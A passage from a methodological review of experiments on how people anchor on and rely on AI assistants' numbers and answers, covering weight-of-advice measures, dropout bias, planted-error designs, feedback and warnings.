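The reflective version's apparent benefit was not statistically significant, and it depends on the scale used. In the adjusted figures, the high-anchor median was about 41 times the low-anchor median without an assistant and about 67 times with the reflective one, so the anchoring effect was larger with the reflective assistant when measured as a ratio.

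The anchor came from the survey question, not the assistant, so the fall from 0.48 to 0.04 doesn't show that people don't anchor on chat assistants. The assistant was a second source of information, and people who copied its answer would have avoided the anchor's influence completely. With required use, the adjusted medians were about 8,800 and 9,700, both close to the truth, as we would expect if many people copied the assistant.

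The experiment measures how well an assistant removes the effect of an outside anchor. It doesn't measure the pull of the assistant's own number. To measure that, BIT would have had to vary the assistant's number at random. If Pip had wrongly told everyone that 20,000 babies are born each day, and everyone had believed it, both groups would have answered 20,000 and the index would have been 0.

#### Who was left at the end

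Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. BIT could analyse only the people who finished, and while nearly everyone working without the assistant did, three in ten of those who had to use it dropped out. Finishers were younger than those who dropped out, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. The four groups of finishers still looked fairly similar on these characteristics, but they may have differed in ways that BIT did not measure, such as patience.

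If impatient people stayed close to any anchor and also quit when a study made them chat, the required-use group would lose many of them, while the group without an assistant would keep most. The gap would then be smaller with the assistant even if Pip had no effect.

BIT used a method called Lee bounds to check how much uneven dropout could distort its results. To compare groups with completion rates of 94% and 70%, a researcher discards about a quarter of the finishers from the first group, choosing those whose removal weakens the result most, then repeats the calculation with the removals that strengthen it most. The true effect should lie between the two results, provided that the treatment made no one less likely to quit. In the worst case, some of BIT's anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse.

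The worst case is probably too pessimistic. Losing impatient people might narrow the gap, but it is unlikely to also leave both medians close to the right answer. The assistant very likely reduced anchoring, though dropout makes it hard to say by how much.

A placebo conversation for the group without an assistant would have made the time and effort more equal between groups. Asking the most important question early also helps, because fewer people have dropped out by then. Requiring a conversation does not necessarily make people drop out. Argyle and colleagues required six turns of conversation in half of their conditions and report very low dropout.

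BIT also asked participants whether they had used a search engine or other outside help, and the groups' answers differed noticeably. In an online study, participants in the "no assistant" group could still have used one on their own.

The same experiment tested other biases, and the assistant did not reduce all of them. A question about sunk costs tested whether people keep a hotel booking because they have already paid for it, even when a better room is free. Having paid a large sum raised the share who kept the booking by 29 percentage points without the assistant and by 16 points when participants had to use it. In a question about choosing a driving route, the influence of one unlucky journey fell from 32 points to 10. But the assistant made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive. When BIT later gave participants new questions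 about sunk costs and decoys without the assistant, the groups did not differ significantly.

### Questions the model can and can't answer

Gemini could plausibly answer the question about births from memory, which matters a lot for the result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions but gave answers close to the anchors when asked about invented quantities, such as facts about made-up commodities. Telling the model that the study was about anchoring made little difference.

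The paper points out that returning the anchor may be perfectly rational, though it looks like an extreme bias. The commodity was invented, so the anchor was the only information the model had. To separate bias from sensible use of a clue, researchers would need questions on which the model has partial information, and the paper did not test any.

In an experiment like BIT's, the same assistant could appear to reduce anchoring or to cause it, depending on which questions the researcher chose. On a familiar question, the assistant would give both groups roughly the same answer, and the outside anchor would lose its influence. On an invented question, an assistant that has seen the anchor might repeat it, so the user would see the number a second time, now as advice.

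This anchoring result comes from one model, and a published index for one model is a poor guide to others, which may behave differently. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites several experiments in which anchors did shift the estimates of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models, to varying degrees. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, anchor, question and rule for handling outliers, to show how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

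The practical answer is a pilot on the exact model and prompt that participants will use. The researcher asks each question many times, with no anchor, a low anchor and a high anchor. The right items then depend on the aim:

- To test whether an assistant removes an outside anchor, use questions that it answers correctly in all three versions.
- To test whether it passes an anchor on, use questions that it can't answer from memory. A jar of coins that the researcher has filled is better than an invented commodity, because it has a true answer and the study can measure accuracy too.
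- To test the pull of the assistant's own number, use questions on which people have partial knowledge and a shifted answer would still be believable.

Well-known puzzles cause a further problem because the model's training data may include the experiment. BIT's decoy question was a familiar one about magazine subscriptions. When BIT tested it with the decoy removed, Pip could mistake the question for an example of price anchoring and treat the more expensive option as a trick. Even naming an experiment can change a model's behaviour. In a conformity test in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B followed a unanimous wrong majority in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the famous experiment, but never when it described an ordinary group task.

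Researchers should therefore use fresh questions and keep the name of the bias out of the assistant's instructions. In its instructions for the births question, BIT gave Pip the anchor and the note about randomness, and invited it to mention any effect the first part of the question might have on the second. This hint is reasonable when testing a tool meant to reduce bias, but an ordinary assistant would not get it.

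### Keeping the assistant the same

A commercial model can change partway through a study. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that providers update models without notice, and advises researchers to record dates and exact versions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes how the effect of an update between two rounds of data collection can be mistaken for a treatment effect. Both papers discuss experiments on models, but the same problem can arise in experiments on users. If a researcher tests a flattering assistant in March and a neutral one in April, an update in between could create or hide a difference. Running both conditions at the same time prevents this, since an update then affects both groups.

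Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, explain why studies should report more than a product name. "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, and the same model may behave differently on a website and through a direct software connection, which have different hidden instructions. The checklist calls on researchers to report the dated model version, the exact prompts, the settings and whether the assistant had a memory of earlier sessions. Memory is especially risky when participants share an account, because one person's chat could influence the advice the next person gets.

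Replies can vary even when researchers fix the model's settings. Temperature controls how much a model's wording varies, but replies can differ slightly even at zero, and GPT-5 doesn't let researchers set it at all. The checklist makes conversation transcripts optional because too few of the experts who voted on it wanted to require them. But transcripts are hard to do without in a study of live chats, because nothing else records what each participant saw.

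### Deception and debriefing

BIT told participants that the anchor was "generated at random". Chance decided whether a person saw 100 or 50,000, but the researchers had chosen both numbers. A participant who suspected this might have taken the figure as a hint. Researchers can make the statement true by having the software draw any number between 100 and 50,000. The analysis then estimates how much answers rise with the number drawn.

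Deceiving participants about the assistant does more damage. Collins, who criticised the experiment that overstated an AI's accuracy, notes that experimental economists forbid deception, partly because it erodes trust in experimenters. That distrust affects the measurements, because participants who give an assistant's answer a weight of only 0.3 may doubt the assistant or suspect that the researcher has tampered with it.

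Researchers who need wrong answers can often find real ones by putting a large set of questions to the model and keeping some that it gets wrong. They can then tell participants truthfully how often the model is right on the questions they will see. However, the questions a good model gets wrong tend to be unusual. Researchers can instead alter some answers and warn participants that they have done so, which is also honest but makes people more suspicious than they would be in everyday use.

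A live model under randomised instructions involves less deception, since the researcher can truthfully tell participants that they will talk to an AI and withhold only its instructions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* went further and assured all participants that the study contained no deception, which gave them good reason to believe that their chat partner was what it appeared to be and that the money at stake was real.

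When a study misleads people, a general statement that "some answers were inaccurate" is a weak correction. Participants who saw 660 km should learn both the assistant's real answer, 600 km, and the true distance. The debriefing has to come after the last measurement, because a correction would destroy the effect under study. If the researcher wants to test people again a month later, they stay misinformed until then. A wrong distance between two cities is unlikely to hurt anyone in that time, but a wrong drug dose could.

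## Measuring how far an assistant's number moves an estimate

Researchers usually measure how far an assistant's number moves an estimate with an advice-taking task. Participants make a first estimate, see the assistant's number, and then give a final estimate with both numbers still on the screen. They repeat this with other questions, and the researcher pays them for accuracy.

Payment should cover both the first and final estimates. If only the final one earns money, people may type a careless first guess and then abandon it, which makes the advice look more influential than it was. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) collected 60 estimates from each participant and paid for one chosen at random, so participants had the same reason to put effort into each estimate.

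The researcher then calculates each person's weight of advice, the share of the gap that they covered.

In the alternative design, nobody gives a first estimate, and randomly assigned groups see different versions of the assistant's number. In the earlier example, the groups saw 540 km and 660 km, and their average estimates differed by 60 km, so the anchoring index was 60 / 120 = 0.5. If each person's estimate is a weighted average of their own guess and the advice, with the same weights whichever number they see, this index equals the average weight of advice.

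*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, contains recent results from this design, though the anchors came from the survey, not an AI. People who first considered whether the United Nations has more or fewer than 12 African countries gave estimates that averaged 26.4. Those who considered 65 instead averaged 48.2, which gives an index of 0.41. When people estimated the height of the tallest redwood tree after anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet, the index was 0.74. The index varies a lot between questions, so a study needs several.

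Asking for a first estimate is better when the researcher wants to know how individuals differ, or how close each person comes to the best weight. It also usually needs fewer participants, because people's first estimates account for much of the variation in their final ones. Separate groups are better when stating a guess would change how people use the advice, or when people would rarely guess before asking. This second case is common with chat assistants, since most people who ask one for a distance haven't settled on a figure. Separate groups also have a statistical advantage, because the researcher chooses the divisor in the anchoring index, whereas the divisor in the weight of advice depends on each person's first guess and can be close to zero.

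### Five people and one piece of advice

Suppose five people estimate the distance between two cities, and the assistant tells all of them 600 km.

| Person | First estimate | Final estimate | Movement | Gap to advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 450 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 500 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Chloe | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Dev | 590 | 620 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
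| Ewa | 700 | 720 | 20 | −100 | −0.2 |

Dev's weight is above 1 because he went past the advice, and Ewa's is below 0 because she moved away from it. They may have distrusted the assistant, or they may have remembered something about the route when they reconsidered.

Dev moved less than Ana, but his weight is 12 times hers because he started only 10 km from the advice. If he had started at 598 km, his weight would have been 22 / 2 = 11. If he had started at 600 km, his weight would have been undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

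The average for the group depends heavily on what the researcher does about Dev and Ewa:

| Rule | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Keep every ratio | 0.81 |
| Truncate: set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1 | 0.45 |
| Drop anyone whose gap is under 20 km | 0.26 |
| Drop small gaps, then truncate | 0.31 |

Truncation stops one extreme ratio from dominating the average, but it can also make people appear to rely on advice they ignored. For example, 100 people might each start 100 km from the advice, ignore it, and still change their estimates slightly. If half move 20 km towards the advice and half move 20 km away, their weights are 0.2 and −0.2, which correctly average to 0. Truncation turns every −0.2 into 0 and raises the average to 0.1.

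Dropping small gaps creates a different problem, because it removes people who nearly agreed with the assistant to begin with, and they may know more about the question than the others do. The average then describes only people who disagreed with the assistant. Researchers should choose a rule before they see the data and report the results under the alternative rules.

### Using a regression instead

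A regression avoids dividing by each person's gap. It finds the values of a, b and c that best predict people's final estimates:

final estimate = a + b × first estimate + c × advice + error

Suppose b is 0.6 and c is 0.4. If two people make the same first estimate and one then sees a number 10 km higher than the other does, that person's final estimate would be 4 km higher on average. The constant, a, measures any general drift up or down. If a is 0 and b and c add up to 1, the final estimate is a weighted average of the first estimate and the assistant's number, and c is a weight of advice.

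For this to work, the advice has to vary. Everyone in the example saw 600 km, so the regression can't distinguish the effect of the advice from a general drift. A researcher can get round this by assuming that there is no drift and that the weights add up to 1, which leaves a simpler equation:

final estimate − first estimate = c × (advice − first estimate) + error

For the five people, the best-fitting c is 0.12, lower than any of the averages in the table. An average of ratios counts everyone equally, but the regression weights each person's ratio by the square of their gap, so Chloe, with a gap of 300 km, counts 900 times as much as Dev, with a gap of 10 km. Dev no longer distorts the result, but Chloe, who didn't move, now has 60% of the total weight. The regression therefore mostly describes people who disagreed strongly with the assistant.

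The same thing happens in real data from the forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, where 69 people acted as city managers and predicted, for example, how many applications a grant programme would receive. The game presented some recommendations as coming from an AI, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance and no language model was involved.

| Supposed source | Average weight of advice | Regression weight |
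|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The company AI ranks last by one method and first by the other. Here the regression weights are higher than the averages, which suggests that people moved a larger share of the way toward the number they were given when it was far from their own estimate.

The researchers left out rounds in which the first forecast was less than five units from the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and truncated the remaining ratios. These choices made little difference to the averages. Across every combination of four minimum gaps, from anything above zero up to ten units, with and without truncation, the average stayed at 0.38 or 0.39 for the company AI, at 0.41 for the personal AI, and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the human expert. Cases like Dev's, where the first forecast is close to the advice, were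 rare, and the five-unit rule removed only 3 of 414 rounds.

Neither ranking is good evidence about how people respond to the labels. The regression weights are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.79 for the company AI and 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal AI. Including five more people raised the company AI's weight from 0.65 to 0.70. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so people might have relied less on a source because its task was easier rather than because they trusted it less.

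A regression can also estimate the weight people give to each of two advisers at once, which a single ratio can't. When participants saw recommendations from both AIs, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the company AI's, 0.28 to the personal AI's and 0.35 to their own first forecast.

### Pathologists who looked twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts with a working AI, an image-detection network rather than a language model. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

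To avoid ratios outside the range from 0 to 1, the researchers used a measure from Lee and colleagues' study of AI and anchoring:

relative weight = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. This keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it also gives a positive score to someone who moves away from the advice. Ewa, who moved 20 km away from it, would score 20 / (20 + 120) = 0.14.

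The pathologists' relative weight averaged 0.51 overall, 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.55 for their own earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's unaided one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the pathologists anchored on the AI whether it helped or harmed them, though less when it harmed them.

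The two-week gap makes these figures hard to interpret. A pathologist who ignored the AI would still give a slightly different answer on a second look. If all the estimates have independent errors of similar size, the second answer will tend to be as far from the first as it is from the AI's, and the relative weight will average 0.5 even without any influence from the AI.

The regression has the same problem, because a second look and the AI's estimate both track the true percentage. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 20 and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The AI's estimate would then have a coefficient of 0.44, the same as in the study, even if the pathologists ignored it. When the AI was closer to the truth than the first look, a second look would also tend to land nearer the AI's estimate, which could explain part of the difference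 between 0.74 and 0.30.

These calculations probably exaggerate the problem. The same person is likely to misjudge an image in the same way twice, which would keep the second answer closer to the first. The experts' average error also fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, so they probably made some use of the AI. We can't tell how much, because the study had no control group that assessed the images twice without the AI, which would have shown how far estimates move anyway.

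The effect of time pressure is uncertain for a similar reason. Unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure, and noisier first estimates are enough to raise the relative weight.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the experts changed their answer on whether an image had the 25% of tumour cells needed for a DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer, and in 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to its right one. Some of these switches would presumably have happened without the AI.

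### ChatGPT's numbers and other students' numbers

Fu and Hanaki asked for the first estimate immediately before showing the advice, which included real answers from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In the main experiment, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. An older language model, GPT-2, had written the rest. After each first estimate, 45 students saw an estimate from GPT-4 (called ChatGPT in the experiment), and the other 42 saw one from another participant.

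The researchers left out 116 cases in which the advice equalled the first estimate, and kept negative ratios as they were. The average weight was 0.592 for advice from ChatGPT and 0.326 for advice from other students. The second figure is close to the usual average of about 0.3 in research on advice, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

ChatGPT's advice was hardly more accurate than the other students', though. Its estimates were off by 27.9 percentage points on average and theirs by 28.1, while participants' own first estimates were off by about 29. If these errors were independent, the best weight to give the advice would have been about half in both groups, so participants gave ChatGPT a little too much weight and their peers too little. Their final errors were almost the same, at 26.6 points with ChatGPT and 27.3 with peers.

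Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions in 2025 with 133 new students. The weight on other students' estimates was almost unchanged at 0.322, but the weight on ChatGPT was 0.505, lower than before. Estimates from linguists, a new source, received 0.551. Comparing the linguists with the earlier ChatGPT group would have suggested that students preferred ChatGPT to experts, while the comparison within 2025 points the other way. The later comparison is more reliable because the procedure was the same for both groups. (The earlier sessions took place in 2023 and 2024, when the students used ChatGPT less often.)

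Fu and Hanaki also analysed whether students used the advice separately from how far they moved if they did, which let them include cases where the ratio is undefined. A larger gap made students more likely to use the advice, but those who used it covered a smaller share of the gap. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with an AI for rating companies' credit, which was not a language model. The average weight can therefore stay the same while both parts of the response change.

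### An early study with right and wrong advice

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) adapted the weight of advice to multiple-choice questions. In the study, 118 students answered 2,828 questions in 25 subjects by dividing 100% among four possible answers, before and after seeing ChatGPT's choice. The weight was the increase in the probability they gave to that choice, divided by the largest possible increase. A student who went from 40% to 70% moved 30 of a possible 60 points, which gives a weight of 0.5. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the advice came from a version of GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models.

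Zhang set 166 negative weights to 0, and the average weight was 0.367. Students would have scored best with a constant weight of 0.61, so on the whole they used the advice too little. The advised answer was correct 42% of the time even when students gave it a probability of 10% or less. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or an "expert" made no significant difference.

Students also gave correct advice only 0.013 more weight than wrong advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may still have been able to tell the two apart, because the difference rose to 0.029 and became significant once Zhang accounted for how accurate the adviser had been so far. It was larger still after an adjustment for students' initial answers, but only among those who saw a written justification. A justification may contain a mistake that students can see, whereas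 a letter from A to D gives them little to check.

Students learned the correct answer after each question, and they gave more weight to an adviser with a good record. The weight they gave the chatbot rose by 0.06 for every 10-point rise in the accuracy they had reason to expect from it.

### Telling anchoring from learning

When people give more weight to a more accurate adviser, it is a sign that they are learning, or treating the adviser's number as evidence. In anchoring, a number pulls people's estimates toward it even when it is poor evidence. An average weight of 0.5 could come from either learning or anchoring.

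Adding a random shift to the assistant's number shows how much of the movement the number caused. If the pathologists had ignored the AI, their average estimates would have been the same whether the shift was up or down. The Osaka experiment did something close to this. GPT-4 had assessed each article 24 times, and students saw randomly selected answers, so researchers could compare students who read the same article but saw different numbers. But a random shift alone can't separate anchoring from learning, because someone with good reason to trust the assistant will follow the shifted number too.

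Telling users how accurate the assistant is helps with this. In the earlier example, where errors were independent and the standard deviations were 20 for the user and 10 for the model, the best weight on the model's number was 0.8. If the model's standard deviation were 40, the best weight would be 0.2. A researcher can vary the accuracy by adding small random shifts to one group's numbers and large ones to the other's, then truthfully tell each group how accurate its assistant is. If the groups give weights of 0.7 and 0.25, they are treating the number as evidence. If both give 0.5, they are ignoring its accuracy, as anchoring would predict, although a habit of averaging the two estimates would produce the same result. Telling a further group that its number is purely random would help to distinguish anchoring from averaging, since people have no reason to average their estimate with a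 random number.

People may also need experience with an AI before they respond to its accuracy. Kovach and colleagues propose giving participants feedback on the AI's accuracy and their own, to test whether they learn how reliable each is or keep relying on habit.

All the weights above come from answers people gave while looking at the advice or just after. A later test without the assistant would show whether the number changed what they believed or only what they entered. Suppose people who saw 660 km initially gave estimates 60 km higher than people who saw 540 km. If the difference is still 45 km a week later, three-quarters of the effect has lasted.

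Some people may remember their first answer. The researcher can therefore also ask a question that depends on the distance but has a different kind of answer, such as how many hours the drive would take. People who now believe the cities are further apart should give a longer time. If the number shifted only their estimate in kilometres, there is less reason to expect their answer in hours to change.

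## Measuring reliance on right and wrong answers

When participants choose between answers instead of estimating a number, researchers usually measure reliance by counting how often participants adopt the assistant's choice, rather than by calculating a weight of advice. The count means little unless the researcher knows which of the assistant's answers were wrong. In a planted-error design, the researcher has the assistant answer some questions wrongly and the rest correctly. The researcher should choose the questions that get wrong answers at random for each participant, so that these questions are no harder on average than the rest.

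### From agreement to appropriate reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the assistant's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this mixes people who relied on the assistant with people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch rate avoids this problem. Participants answer first, then see the assistant's answer, and the researcher counts how often they change their minds when the two answers differ.

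If a question has two possible answers, one side of every disagreement is right, which gives four outcomes:

| | Person switches | Person keeps their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | Correct switching | Under-reliance |
| Assistant is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct refusal |

Appropriate reliance means high rates of both correct switching and correct refusal. A study needs to report both, because someone who always switches scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, and someone who never switches does the reverse. (With more than two options, the person and the assistant can both be wrong, and those cases need a category of their own.)

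Suppose people switch to the assistant's answer in 70% of disagreements when it is right and in 40% when it is wrong. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes cuts these rates to 50% and 20%. Over-reliance has halved, which sounds like a success. But the effect on accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right when the two disagree:

| Per 100 disagreements | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Net gain |
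|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right in 90, no warning | 63 | 4 | 59 |
| Assistant right in 90, warning | 45 | 2 | 43 |
| Assistant right in 50, no warning | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Assistant right in 50, warning | 25 | 10 | 15 |

The warning reduces the number of right answers by 16 with the better assistant and doesn't change it with the worse one. It would help only if the assistant were wrong in more than half of the disagreements. The gap between the two switch rates is 30 percentage points with or without the warning, so the warning makes people less willing to switch but no better at choosing when to switch. A fall in over-reliance alone therefore doesn't show an improvement.

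The warning could still be worthwhile if mistakes are very harmful. With the better assistant, it prevents 2 harmful switches and 18 helpful ones, so it is worthwhile if a harmful switch does more than nine times as much damage as a helpful one does good. That might be true of drug doses, but probably not of quiz questions.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, including a small online repeat of the first. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that springs to mind. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

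In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer.

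Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the assistant's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The 79.8% acceptance rate doesn't show how many people switched to the wrong answer, because nobody gave a first answer. The planted error was also a mistake people tend to make anyway, so some of those who accepted it would have made it without help. Comparing these results with those of people working alone better measures the harm. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles that had them, including those on which people left the chat closed. People opened the chat on 52.8% of these puzzles. If the assistant affected only people who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points, which is a large effect but much smaller than the acceptance rate suggests. By the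 same calculation, right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points when people opened the chat.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", and they count each accepted wrong answer as a case of it. But the final answer doesn't show how much thinking went into it. A participant could work through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrive at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then see the assistant give the same answer.

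Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. People with access answered about 51% of all puzzles correctly, roughly 5 points more than people working alone, so the 12-point rise in confidence was only partly justified. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

#### Time limits, money and feedback

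In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle done without the assistant. It did not significantly change how well people distinguished the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

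| | Control | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Unlike the imaginary warning, the bonus and feedback improved how people responded to both wrong and right advice. People rejected twice as much wrong advice and accepted slightly more of the right advice. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because the same people received both.

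Wrong advice remained costly, though. Compared with working alone, it lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and 19 points in the group with bonuses and feedback. That group did much better alone, so it had more right answers to lose. Overall, its members solved 63.3% of puzzles with the assistant and 64.2% without it. (The figures for working alone come from just one puzzle per person, so these comparisons are rough.)

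#### Optional use and an assistant that is wrong half the time

People chose when to open the chat, so the acceptance rates cover only those who wanted help, and only the puzzles they wanted it on. Frequent users of the chat trusted AI more than other participants, so we can't assume that everyone would accept 80% of wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also found that the more people used the assistant, the more closely their accuracy followed its accuracy, but this may partly reflect the kind of person who uses it a lot. Comparing the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is safer, because people opened the chat without knowing which they would get.

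An assistant that fails half of these puzzles is also much worse than people would expect from everyday use. Nobody told the participants how often it would fail, so Collins's objection that following it may have been sensible applies here too.

The balance of benefit and harm also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it were wrong on one puzzle in 20 and the effects stayed the same size, it would raise average accuracy by 0.95 × 25.2 − 0.05 × 14.3 ≈ 23 points. People might check its answers less if errors were that rare, so each error could lower accuracy more, but the overall benefit would probably still be large.

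### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests feedback without the extra pay. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant, which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

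In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, 123 students | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, 128 students | 90% | 88% | 89% |
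| 3: feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed an assistant less if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference.

In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about, so many people might have changed their answer even without advice. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − confidence) / 2. Someone with 20% confidence in their answer would switch 40% of the time by chance, so the 61% in the first experiment should be compared with a baseline of about 40%. This baseline is an assumption about how unsure people behave. A control group that answered twice without advice would measure the switching rate directly.

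The first two experiments also took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. The third, with 420 students, fixed this by randomly assigning feedback. It was also a harder test, because the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was about 3%.

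After people had seen the assistant be right four times, it persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been almost sure of. This counts as over-reliance, though it is reasonable to trust an adviser with a perfect record. After people had seen it be wrong four times, only 21% switched, which was not significantly above chance. Without feedback, nearly half abandoned their correct answer, even though the assistant had been wrong every time.

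Half of the people in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. They switched answers 17% of the time, compared with 42% of the time for those who had a conversation. A study that deliberately gives people wrong answers without supporting arguments may therefore underestimate how many would accept the same answers from an assistant that argues for those answers.

People's opinions of the assistant did not always match their behaviour. In the second experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had said something incorrect. The average was 4.0 for the assistant that was always wrong and 3.0 for the one that was always right. This difference was significant, but people followed both assistants about equally often. Someone who looked only at the ratings might wrongly conclude that people had relied less on the assistant that was always wrong.

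The experiments also show when people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In 677 pooled disagreements where the assistant's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time, people switched to the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. The estimated gap was only about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. Most of that difference came from people who were right and knew it. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject has little such knowledge.

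In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, participants ended up with the answer GPT-5 argued for in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

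This applies most directly to an assistant that is trying to persuade. An assistant that makes an honest mistake might correct itself when the user objects. Even when instructed to persist, the models gave up defending a false answer 8% of the time. Researchers who plant errors in a live chat should therefore check the transcripts, because only some participants will receive a correction.

### Warnings, highlighting, explanations and sources

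Feedback is hard to provide in everyday use because users often won't learn the right answer for months, if ever. Researchers have therefore tested changes to the assistant's answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three of them in a trial with 400 people: a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting on the parts of the answer about which the model was uncertain, and an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left users to work out the conclusion. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated quantities.

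On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the study's combined measure of appropriate reliance, by reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. Highlighting and implicit answers helped people reject wrong advice. People also appeared to follow less of the right advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. This pattern resembles the effect of the imaginary warning, which made people less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.

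On the estimation task, no remedy improved appropriate reliance. The results also depend on how far someone must move towards the model's number before they count as relying on it, a choice that yes-or-no questions don't require. The researchers tried several thresholds for the weight of advice. Someone who moves a tenth of the way counts as relying on the model at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.5. Highlighting significantly reduced reliance on good advice only at high thresholds, which suggests it made people reluctant to adopt the model's number in full.

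Half of the advice in this trial was wrong, which favours any remedy that lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. As in the worked example, equal falls in the rates of correct and incorrect switching cancel out when the assistant is right in half of the disagreements, but they reduce accuracy when it is usually right. If a study reports both rates, readers can recalculate the net gain for a more accurate assistant.

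The disclaimer's success on the LSAT questions is unusual. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it cites, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them. Unlike a general warning, which applies equally to every answer, such a description helps people decide which answers to doubt.

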